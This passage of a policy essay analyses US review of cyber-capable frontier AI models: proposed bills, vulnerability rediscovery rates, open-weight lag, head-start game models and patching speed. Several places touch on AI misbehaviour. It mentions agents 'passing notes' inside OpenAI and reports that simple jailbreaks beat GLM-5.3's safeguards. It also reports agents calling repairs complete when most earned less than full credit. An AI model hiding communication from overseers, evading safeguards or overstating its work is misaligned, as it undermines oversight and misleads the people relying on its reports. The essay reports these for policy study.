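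The NSA is responsible for defending government networks, so it has good reason to want to see every model that could be used to attack them. But its director also has the power to decide which models count as covered, and the conflict between that power and the agency's own use of the models grows as it obtains more of them.

In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and determines which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch an error. It proposed two changes to address this concentration of power.

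Under the first change, the Defense Department would choose outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term technical work for the government. The Federation names MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon and two others. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. They already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use.

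This would partly address the complaint that developers can't contest a classified benchmark. Assessors with security clearances could find a scoring mistake without revealing the test to anyone else. However, they would be less independent of the NSA than of the companies, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose them and already pays for much of their work. The Federation acknowledges that another layer of assessment takes time and money but considers both manageable. Time could be the bigger problem if the assessors and the agencies both have to finish within 30 days.

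The second change would have NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for the partner list based on an organisation's function. The 30-person company that makes the hospitals' login program might then qualify because so many hospitals depend on it, even though no official or AI developer has heard of it. A large retailer might not qualify, even with better lobbyists. The criteria would also give a rejected applicant something specific to dispute.

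### The autumn releases

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 all appeared after officials finished the framework. Google initially limited Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that apply and have suitable uses for it. Neither limit is evidence of a government request, since Anthropic began restricting Mythos on its own initiative in April and developers often release models in stages for commercial or technical reasons.

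Outsiders have trouble detecting the government's influence because a successful review may leave no trace. A developer could hand over a model, wait 30 days and launch on the date it had planned. The public learned the details of the limits on GPT-5.6 because OpenAI announced that it was limiting the launch at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news".

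Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's "current approach". This suggests that informal approval continued after the summer, though they did not tie the remark to a particular model.

### Auditors by the end of the year

While the framework stayed secret, the White House sought public promises from the same large companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after their leaders met President Trump. Duball reported on 30 September, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that the commitment's four points centred on independent audits and strong internal controls.

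A White House task force, the SI Force, later set 31 December as the deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the same companies, with SpaceX in place of xAI, and reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

Audits could make staged access more trustworthy. An auditor might check whether Anthropic follows its own rules when it vets organisations for Mythos, or whether a partner's former employees can still log in. But each company will hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the client. An auditor also has no authority to decide that a rural hospital should get a model before a bank. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies had already told the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow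 them to", and that audits should be mandatory.

### Four ways to put a review into law

Congress could replace the voluntary arrangement with a statute. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on frontier AI that members had put forward by 4 December. Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft by then.

The oldest bill is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

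Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on 16 October. Two Democratic representatives, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Anthropic's draft |
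|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, relying on independent verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, relying on independent verification organisations | The Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators working inside companies | A court, at the government's request |
| By what standard | Danger, without binding federal safety standards | Conditions for approval before release | Safety standards that the government sets | Imminent catastrophic risk |
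| Power to block | Yes, for dangerous models | Yes, since no advanced model could go out without approval | Yes, plus emergency orders to halt a model | Only if the court agrees |
| Appeal | Ordinary court review, unless the bill limits it | Ordinary court review, unless the bill limits it | "Due process", in the sponsors' words | The court hears the case before any block |
| Latest status | Revised bill, 4 December | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft, 4 December | Leaked 16 October; Anthropic said it would rewrite part of it |

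The entries for Anthropic's draft rely on an October report by The Next Web. Under "appeal", ordinary court review means a company can usually sue over a federal agency's final decision. A lawsuit can take months, so a developer whose model has gone offline also needs a quick way to pause the order or have someone else review it.

The four bills would have changed the dispute over Claude Fable 5 in different ways. The MONITOR Act would have required Anthropic to get approval before the launch on 9 June, so any argument about the model's safeguards would have come before customers depended on it. The FRONTIER Act would have had verification organisations assess the model, but the regulator would have had no binding federal standard to measure a jailbreak against. The SAFE AI Act would eventually supply such a standard. Anthropic's draft would have required Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick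 to persuade a court that the danger was both catastrophic and imminent, which would have been difficult if, as Anthropic found, eight other models could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in that last rule after losing two models for more than two weeks. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. This criticism is persuasive for a clearly dangerous model whose harm is months away. It is less persuasive as a comparison with current law, because lawyers doubt that the government had the power it used in June.

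Moving decisions to the Commerce Department would address one common complaint about the order. Trahan argued in August that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", and Commerce does not spy on foreign networks. But Commerce promotes American business, and under Lutnick it shut down Fable without publishing its evidence. A civilian agency can be as secretive as the NSA unless the law requires it to explain its decisions.

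The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the four. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. Such tests might have caught the agents passing notes inside OpenAI. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against others. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of their development. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties for violations and an emergency power for "serious and immediate danger".

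The bill's emergency power would start almost at once, while most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could halt models without the safety standards that are supposed to guide such decisions.

The bills also have to define which models they cover. The *Section-by-Section Summary* released in July by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) puts the FRONTIER Act's threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, including later substantial changes. A developer can calculate that number itself, which it can't do with the NSA's benchmark. But the number doesn't measure hacking skill, so a smaller model that learns from a stronger one could stay under the limit and still write exploits.

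As reported, the four proposals mainly concern whether a developer may build or release a model at all, rather than the trusted partner list. A regulator that considers only how dangerous a model is could approve or block it without considering the water companies that want to use it to find flaws in their own systems. The SAFE AI Act's power to block an "unacceptably" dangerous release gives a regulator some room to consider such benefits, because what is acceptable may depend on them, but the word alone does not require it.

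The proposals also differed on whether to override state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, noted that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. By December, none of the three congressional bills would override stronger state laws. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a separate Senate draft from September would have overridden state AI laws. It combined the power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

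None of these proposals had become law by 4 December. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help Schiff and Trahan, but President Trump could still veto a bill that replaces the voluntary system.

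## How much time restriction buys: rediscovered flaws and rival models

Congress can decide who controls access to a model, but how much a restriction helps depends on how soon someone else has an equally capable one. The benefit of keeping a software flaw secret also depends on how long others will take to find it.

If that wait is short, restriction achieves little in either case. A long wait lets an intelligence agency keep using a flaw, but nobody repairs it in the meantime. Defenders who have a restricted model can use a long wait to make repairs, so the benefit also depends on how fast they work. The two waits are connected, because a rival state with a model as good as Mythos can probably find secret flaws sooner.

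### How often others find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery, the independent finding of a secret vulnerability by someone else.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, studied records of about 200 zero-days and their exploits, collected between 2002 and 2016. They got the records from a private group of researchers and checked which of the flaws others had since found and disclosed. Others found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws over a year, and less than 1% over 90 days.

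For *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used a much larger dataset of a different kind, with records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when the records showed that separate people or teams had reported it. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently by at least two parties within a year. For Android, the share reached about 20% within 90 days.

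The estimates differ mainly because the studies covered different flaws. Skilled researchers had selected the RAND flaws and turned them into working exploits, so those flaws were probably harder to find than average. Herr, Schneier and Morris looked at popular software that many people were searching for flaws at the same time, often with the same tools and in hope of a reward. A government's stock of flaws is probably more like the RAND collection. But if it includes a flaw in Chrome or Android, the many people searching that software, whose finds produced the higher estimate, could still discover it.

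Both estimates could be too low. Ablon and Bogart could count only discoveries that became public, and a foreign intelligence agency that found the login flaw would keep it secret. Counts from a public bug tracker also stop when the maker issues a patch, because people don't report a flaw that has already been fixed.

Neither study measures how much harm rediscovery does. If the second finder is a researcher who tells the maker, the NSA loses a tool but the hospitals get a patch. Rediscovery is dangerous when the second finder keeps the flaw secret and uses it to attack, and no public data show how often that happens.

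Even a low yearly rate adds up. If p is the chance that somebody else finds a flaw in a given year, the chance that nobody does is 1 − p. If p stays the same, the chance that nobody finds the flaw for t years is (1 − p)^t. The chance that somebody has found it by then is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^t

The NSA used EternalBlue for about five years. At the RAND rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else would find a given flaw in that time is 1 − 0.943^5, or about 25%. At 17%, a rate from the middle of the range in *Taking Stock*, the chance is about 61%. An agency that kept 50 flaws for five years would expect others to find about 13 of them at the lower rate and about 30 at the higher one.

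Given the yearly rates they start from, these five-year figures are probably somewhat too high, because people find the easy flaws first and the yearly rate falls as the remaining ones get harder to find. But the formula also assumes that people keep searching in the same way, and the way they search changed in 2026.

### What AI does to the rediscovery rate

AI should raise p for two reasons. More people can search, because a model supplies skill that used to take years to learn. They should also find more of the same flaws, because teams that give the same code to the same model will often get the same answers, while human teams with different habits may notice different things.

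No rediscovery rate for 2026 comparable to those of 2017 seems to be public, and the available evidence is indirect. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities soared in 2026, and *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a run of critical disclosures that people were calling "Black October". Both suggest that people are finding more flaws, but neither shows that different people are finding the same ones. VulnCheck did report many duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger, but it grouped them with entries that Anthropic had withdrawn.

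As an illustration, suppose that searchers now cover twice as much ground, so that one year of searching counts for two.

| Assumption | Found by others within one year | Found by others within five years |
|---|---|---|
| RAND rate | 5.7% | 25% |
| RAND rate, twice the searching | 11% | 44% |
| 17% rate | 17% | 61% |
| 17% rate, twice the searching | 31% | 84% |

The true increase could be smaller, because much of the new searching may go into software that nobody had checked before, and the flaws agencies keep are probably harder to find than most. It could also be much larger, since models can search around the clock. Either way, an agency that uses the 2017 rates to argue that "nobody but us" will find a flaw is relying on evidence from before these models existed.

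### How far open-weight models trail

The equivalent for a model is its catch-up time, which depends on the rival chosen for comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored close to Mythos within weeks, but attackers gain more from an open-weight model, which its developer cannot monitor or switch off.

The most detailed public measurements are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or figuring out how a finished program works. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models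 released between January and September 2025.

Open models were also cheaper, so an attacker could use them to try more targets on the same budget. One run on the simulated company network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One Opus run cost as much as about 71 V4-Pro runs, although V4-Pro made less progress in the network than either Opus model.

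AISI trusted the results from simulated networks less than those from the short tasks because it had only a few networks. It had not tuned its setup for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It based its costs on the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open models through other providers. GLM-5.2 had only matched models older than Mythos. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

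The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, which provided an early test of how much time restriction buys. In a joint preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the newest closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores.

| Test | Leading US closed models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
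|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress towards a full exploit, on 41 flaws in Chrome | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Chrome flaws exploited all the way to running any code | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the 32-step company network | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview, the first model to do that, had succeeded in three of ten. Kimi K3 therefore reached occasional success on this test just over three months after Mythos Preview, but it was still far behind at writing exploits. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results from them.

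The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's scores may be uneven because Moonshot trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, as a White House official had alleged. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced attack requests, so those outputs would have taught Kimi K3 general skills but few offensive ones. This is speculation, but if it is right, safeguards on a public model make rivals take longer to catch up, as well as hindering direct misuse.

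Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They reported that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. By their account, Z.ai caught up in four to five months. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, because it competes with Z.ai and had justified holding Mythos back by predicting that others would soon catch up.

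Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Both findings could be right if GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits as Mythos did, but less reliably or against easier targets. Epoch AI had measured an average lag of only four months in general ability since January 2026, so open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in other work.

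Meanwhile, closed models kept improving. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the institute's hardest simulated network so far, which has stronger defences than the one Mythos beat and no planted route in. The two OpenAI models broke through in every completed run, with their safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. So an open model that catches up with Mythos still trails the best closed models, but it can find many of the flaws that Mythos could, and those are dangerous wherever defenders have not yet fixed them.

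Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open models are already so useful for attacks that withholding closed ones no longer matters. That may be nearly true for a rural hospital with weak defences, since the British and American testers judged Kimi K3 capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had a foothold. But the argument goes too far for well-defended software, because in July the leading closed models could fully exploit 20 of the Chrome flaws and the best open model could fully exploit none.

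### A game in which the developer sets the head start

Two formal models from 2026 help show how long a restricted period should last. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first by choosing the length of a window. The defender gets the new AI model immediately, while the attacker has to use the previous generation until the window closes. The developer can also set the window to zero, which releases the model to both sides at once, or withhold it from both.

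The defender and the attacker then race over each flaw. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users gradually install. The attacker must either find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each week, each player attempts one step, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it is using.

A step with a weekly chance k of being completed takes 1/k weeks on average, and the average total time is the sum over the steps. The paper estimates that an attacker with Mythos has a weekly chance of 0.31 of finding a flaw and 0.26 of writing the exploit, which makes about 7.1 weeks in total. A defender with Mythos has weekly chances of 0.31 of finding the flaw, 0.31 of writing the patch and 0.37 of testing it, and then needs a week to ship it, which makes about 10.2 weeks. The attacker is therefore ready first on average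 if both have Mythos. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the attacker's chances fall to 0.22 and 0.14 and the average time rises to 11.7 weeks, so the patch comes out first on average.

The defender therefore gains from having a better model than the attacker, while improving both sides' models mostly speeds up the race between them. In the paper's calculations, attack frequency rose from 0.27 when both sides had the old model GPT-4o to 0.34 when both had Mythos, and the defender's losses hardly changed. When only the defender had Mythos, attack frequency fell to 0.26 and the defender's losses fell by more than a quarter.

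For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, the best window was 24 weeks (168 days) if the players were racing over two flaws and 12 weeks if they were racing over one. The answer also depends on what each week of delay costs the developer. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on this, so they chose a plausible value. Five personas, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly chances from benchmark results. When the researchers varied the estimates for Mythos, giving defenders the model first was the best choice in 95% of cases, so the results support some head start much more firmly than they support 168 days.

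The game also assumes that the attacker cannot get a comparable model from anyone else. GLM-5.3 came out four to five months after Mythos, and the 168-day window lasts about five and a half months. If GLM-5.3 is as capable as Anthropic reported, the attacker would have caught up before the window closed.

### When attackers have other ways to get a model

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops that assumption. The model compares permanent control with early access for chosen defenders followed by open release, and with immediate open release, either with safeguards or almost without them. It counts the effects on three groups:

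- Sophisticated adversaries, such as states, can steal a model, train their own on its outputs or buy access through intermediaries.
- Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is freely available.
- Ordinary defenders are numerous and scattered, and many lack the means to find a substitute.

While access is restricted, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders each get an adequate substitute at a random time. Commey assumes that each group's chance of getting one stays constant over time, so a group that waits six months on average has a rate of two a year.

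Restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over ordinary defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster. If a foreign intelligence agency needs six months to find a substitute and a water company needs two years, withholding the model delays the water company more. But this does not prove that the developer should release the model, because opportunistic attackers have little access to substitutes. An open release would give them almost the full benefit at once, and nobody could undo the release.

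Commey also gives a formula for the chance that a head start does its job, meaning that a chosen defender has protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute and before the developer opens access. Let μ be the defender's yearly rate of finishing, λ the adversary's yearly rate of finding a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. The chance is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

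The fraction is the defender's chance of finishing before the adversary if the window never closes. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

Suppose adversaries need six months on average, so λ is 2. A fast defender, who finds the missing length check and patches the hospitals' computers in three months on average, has a μ of 4. A slow one, who needs 12 months, has a μ of 1.

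| Length of window | Fast defender protected in time | Slow defender protected in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 52% | 18% |
| 6 months | 63% | 26% |
| 12 months | 67% | 32% |
| No end | 67% | 33% |

Extending the window from six to 12 months adds at most six percentage points, while helping the slow defender become a fast one adds 37 points within the original six months. So a developer or government that wants more from a restricted period would usually do better to pay for patching than to extend the restriction.

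Unlike in this example, an open model becomes available to every attacker on the same day. If it were released five months into a longer window, and no attacker had a substitute before then, 81% of fast defenders and 34% of slow ones would have finished in time.

Commey does not recommend a particular length of restriction. With the paper's illustrative starting values, the best window was 1.7 years, close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed. Each of the four policies came out best in some of the 2,048 combinations of values Commey tried. Open release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them and permanent control in 18.3%, but those shares changed a great deal with the ranges Commey chose. Nobody has measured the two rates that matter most in the formula. AISI's figure of four to seven months is the lag between release dates, and a state that steals a model or trains its own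 could have an equivalent sooner.

### Whether models repair as well as they attack

Both formal models assume that a finished patch works. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) reported how often AI agents' repairs work. Landolt was also one of its researchers.

A model may have seen the published fix for a known flaw during training, which would make it look better at repair than it is. The researchers therefore built five test environments around flaws that had no specific public fix. They had privately reported some of these flaws to the software makers, who had not yet patched them. AI agents tried to either exploit each flaw or repair it without breaking the program, and automatic tests graded the results from 0 to 1.

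Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. In two of those three, no repair earned any credit. Success means different things for attack and repair, so the size of the difference means little, but a repair score of zero is bad for defenders under any standard.

A larger comparison used 209 memory flaws that were already public. The missing length check belongs to the same broad family.

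| Model | Flaws exploited | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.5 exploited 40 more flaws than the older GPT-5.3-Codex but repaired only three more. If newer models generally improve more at attack than at repair, giving everybody the same model will help attackers more with each release. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though, and results on a separate set of cryptographic tasks favored repair.

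Heldt and colleagues also checked whether repairs held up. After an agent's changes had stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit still worked in 92 of 524 checks (about 18%), although some checks covered unfinished work. In a harsher experiment, an attacking agent could read each repair and respond to it, and it won 115 of 117 rounds. The attacker also won a round if the repair had merely broken the program, and the rounds built on each other, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary patches.

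The agents often overestimated their own work. Among 12 repairs of nonpublic flaws that agents described as complete, nine earned less than full credit.

In the login program, for example, an agent might add a length check to the sign-in page but overlook the password-reset page, which copies the same user name into the same space. The maker would ship the patch and the hospitals would install it, but an attacker who studied the patch could look for the other route. The study did not measure how long repairs took. But if some patches need a second round, the defender takes longer on average to be truly protected, which brings a fast defender in the table above closer to a slow one.

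### How fast defenders patch

Landolt and colleagues used an average of 63 days for software companies to fix a flaw, and assumed that better models would not speed up the installation of fixes. SecurityWeek's *Is Patching Dead?* cites more recent figures from Verizon's annual data breach report. Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, up from 32 the year before, and fully patched only 26% of these flaws. These were urgent cases, so organisations probably take longer to patch ordinary flaws.

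Attackers move much faster. In March 2026, researchers at the security firm Sysdig saw attackers exploit a flaw within 20 hours of its publication, working only from its description. Another firm, Mandiant, estimated that exploitation began on average seven days before a flaw became public. Danelle Au, who wrote the SecurityWeek article, works in security marketing and has a commercial reason to say that patching is no longer enough. But the figures come from other companies' research and are consistent with the slow repairs under Project Glasswing.

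The four to seven months that rival models take to catch up must cover finding and fixing a flaw as well as the median 43 days that hospitals take to install the patch. If the login program's maker had received Mythos on 7 April and found the missing check within a week, it could have shipped a patch six weeks later, on 26 May. At the median speed, half the hospitals would have been safe by 8 July, before GLM-5.3 came out in August. A maker that joined when Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June and worked just as fast would have reached half the hospitals only on 2 September, after GLM-5.3's release. Late partners had a much shorter head start than the first ones, and in both cases the other half of the hospitals would still have been exposed.

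Attackers can sometimes study a patch before users get it. Mozilla, for instance, publishes the code of its security fixes before it ships the updated Firefox. In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could use that interval to build a working attack for about $1,000 in computing costs. The attack compromised six recent Firefox releases. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read any file on the victim's computer.

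An attacker who works this way does not need to find a zero-day, because the defenders have already found it. When Mozilla fixed flaws in the spring, GLM-5.3 was not yet available during the interval before most users could install the fixes, but it is available now. The same applies to any open-source program whose maintainers publish a fix before most users can install it, including many of the programs that Anthropic scanned with Mythos.

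## How the review would have to change to govern model access

Nobody seems to have published a full plan for extending the VEP to AI models. *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, comes closest in name because it proposes updating the VEP. It separately proposes three standards for access to models: independent verification before access expands, broad but curated access through transparent processes, and rigorous data behind published claims about what a model can do. Section 710 of the Senate's intelligence bill could bring weaknesses in AI systems into the VEP, but it does not address who may use a model.

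Other proposals deal with access without copying the VEP. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) asks AI companies to publish how they decide who gets what kind of access, and calls the existing procedures "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical substantiation". Comcast staff writing for Aspen Digital want a public debate to set common rules that balance "the equities of appropriate stakeholders". They think the government already has the authority to bring those stakeholders together and lacks only a repeatable process.

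The most specific standard comes from De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that governments may reasonably inspect such models before release. The test of a review is whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it:

1. What makes a model subject to review?
2. How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out?
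3. Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do about a decision it believes is wrong?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

Executive Order 14409 only partly answers these questions. For example, it limits the government's early access to 30 days but does not specify what happens if the reviewers have not finished by then. The VEP charter answers most of the questions for software flaws, but several of its rules would not work for models.

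| Rule | VEP, for a flaw | Changed rule, for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The flaw is newly discovered and not publicly known | The model beats the best open-weight model on a cyber benchmark, even if the company uses it only internally |
| Owner | The government holds the flaw | The company owns the model and takes part in the review |
| Members | Ten departments and agencies, with the NSA as secretariat | The same ten plus agencies for hospitals and water, with a civilian secretariat |
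| Criteria | The flaw's danger and its value to the government | What the model adds to the tools that attackers and defenders already have |
| Outcomes | Disseminate or restrict | A fixed range of access levels, each with an end date |
| Deadline and default | One to seven business days for most steps; disclose | 30 days in total; release as the developer planned |
| Appeal | Member agencies with a stake | Also the developer and refused applicants |
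| Repeat review | Within a year | Within 90 days, or at once if an open model catches up |
| Public reports | Yearly figures | Yearly figures and prompt notice of each restriction |

### What starts a review

A flaw is either publicly known or not, but hacking skill comes in degrees. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will face review. Encryption export rules offer a precedent. The government published the key lengths that brought a product under control but kept its assessment methods classified.

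The equivalent for AI could be a threshold of training computation, such as the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶ operations. But a developer can keep its training below that threshold, or add dangerous skills afterwards with little extra computation. De Mooy would therefore use the threshold only to decide which models to test.

The tests also need a threshold. In his essay discussing Mythos and the VEP, Dean Ball proposed that the threshold should never be lower than the score of the best open-weight model in the world, and should rise whenever a better one comes out. His proposal is also the best reply to the objection that no American review would cover open-weight or foreign models.

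The objection is serious. Uren (2026), in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, describes how Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used older commercial and open-weight models, directed by software, to rediscover bugs that Mythos had found. Uren concluded that holding back the newest models for 90 days would probably achieve less than officials hoped. An Aspen Digital article reports that a researcher has used the open-weight model Kimi K3 to find new flaws in real software.

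Under Ball's rule, the board would ignore abilities that anyone can download, and a restriction would no longer be justified once an open model caught up. This works for closed models as long as the best of them stay months ahead of open ones, but not for an open model that surpasses all earlier models. If an American company is about to publish one, the board would have to review it before release, so the government would have to drop the current framework's reported exclusion of open models. If a Chinese company publishes one, the board can only speed up defenders' access to something better.

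A benchmark score also doesn't show which flaws a model finds. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the company Echo ran Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. All three models found only one of them, and 100 were each found by a single model. Three projects are a small sample, but if the pattern holds, a model that scores no better than a free one can still expose flaws that nobody else has found. Reviewers should therefore look at a sample of a model's findings as well as its score.

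The trigger also has to cover models that a company uses only internally. The order's 30-day period is tied to a planned release to partners, so it might never begin for a company with no such plan. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. A foreign state that stole one could have better hacking tools than American agencies that didn't know the model existed.

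The institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration's approach, suggests three remedies. Officials could interpret the order's voluntary framework as covering internal models, the president could require companies to hand them over, or companies could report regularly on what their best internal models can do. Under all three, a company would have to disclose any model that matches or beats its own best score.

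A company that constantly trains new versions could trigger a review every few weeks. Everyone would have less work if companies reported monthly and the board opened a full review only when a model first crossed the threshold or beat the last reviewed model by a set margin. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino want CAISI to negotiate agreements for testing internal models, because its existing agreements seem to cover only models that companies intend to release. While a model is still internal, the board would mostly decide how well the company must guard it and which staff may use it.

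### What the law allows

Presidents could run the VEP by policy alone because the government already holds the flaws it reviews. But the government needs legal authority or the company's consent to inspect a company's model or delay its release.

Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, looked for such a power in three statutes. They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because either would need a stretched reading that courts would probably reject. They examined the Defense Production Act of 1950 more closely, because President Biden had relied on it in a 2023 order requiring tests of AI models. President Trump rescinded that order in 2025.

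Title I of the act lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts necessary for national defence. Title III offers loans and grants for producing critical goods. Title VII lets agencies gather information from industry, including by inspecting a company's records and property. This comes closest to a power to inspect a model, but Ball and Frazier think its purpose is to find weak points in supply chains. They conclude that forcing a company to disclose a model does not fit neatly under any part of the act.

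Ball and Frazier's analysis, published on 5 May, does not discuss export controls, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick used against Anthropic five weeks later. Those controls do not let the government keep a model from an American hospital whose staff are all American citizens, although the June letter had that effect.

| Step in a model review | Likely legal basis |
|---|---|
| Make agencies sit on a board, meet deadlines and publish results | The president's own instructions |
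| Test a model before release | The developer's consent |
| Keep a model from foreign nationals | Export controls, though lawyers dispute whether they cover use over the internet |
| Make a developer submit a model, including one it uses only internally | Probably a new statute |
| Stop a developer from giving a model to Americans | Probably a new statute |
| Give developers and refused applicants a binding appeal to an independent body | A new statute |

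The institute's suggestion that the president could require companies to hand over internal models therefore has a weak legal basis. De Mooy likewise points out that an executive order cannot create new mandatory rules unless a law already authorizes them.

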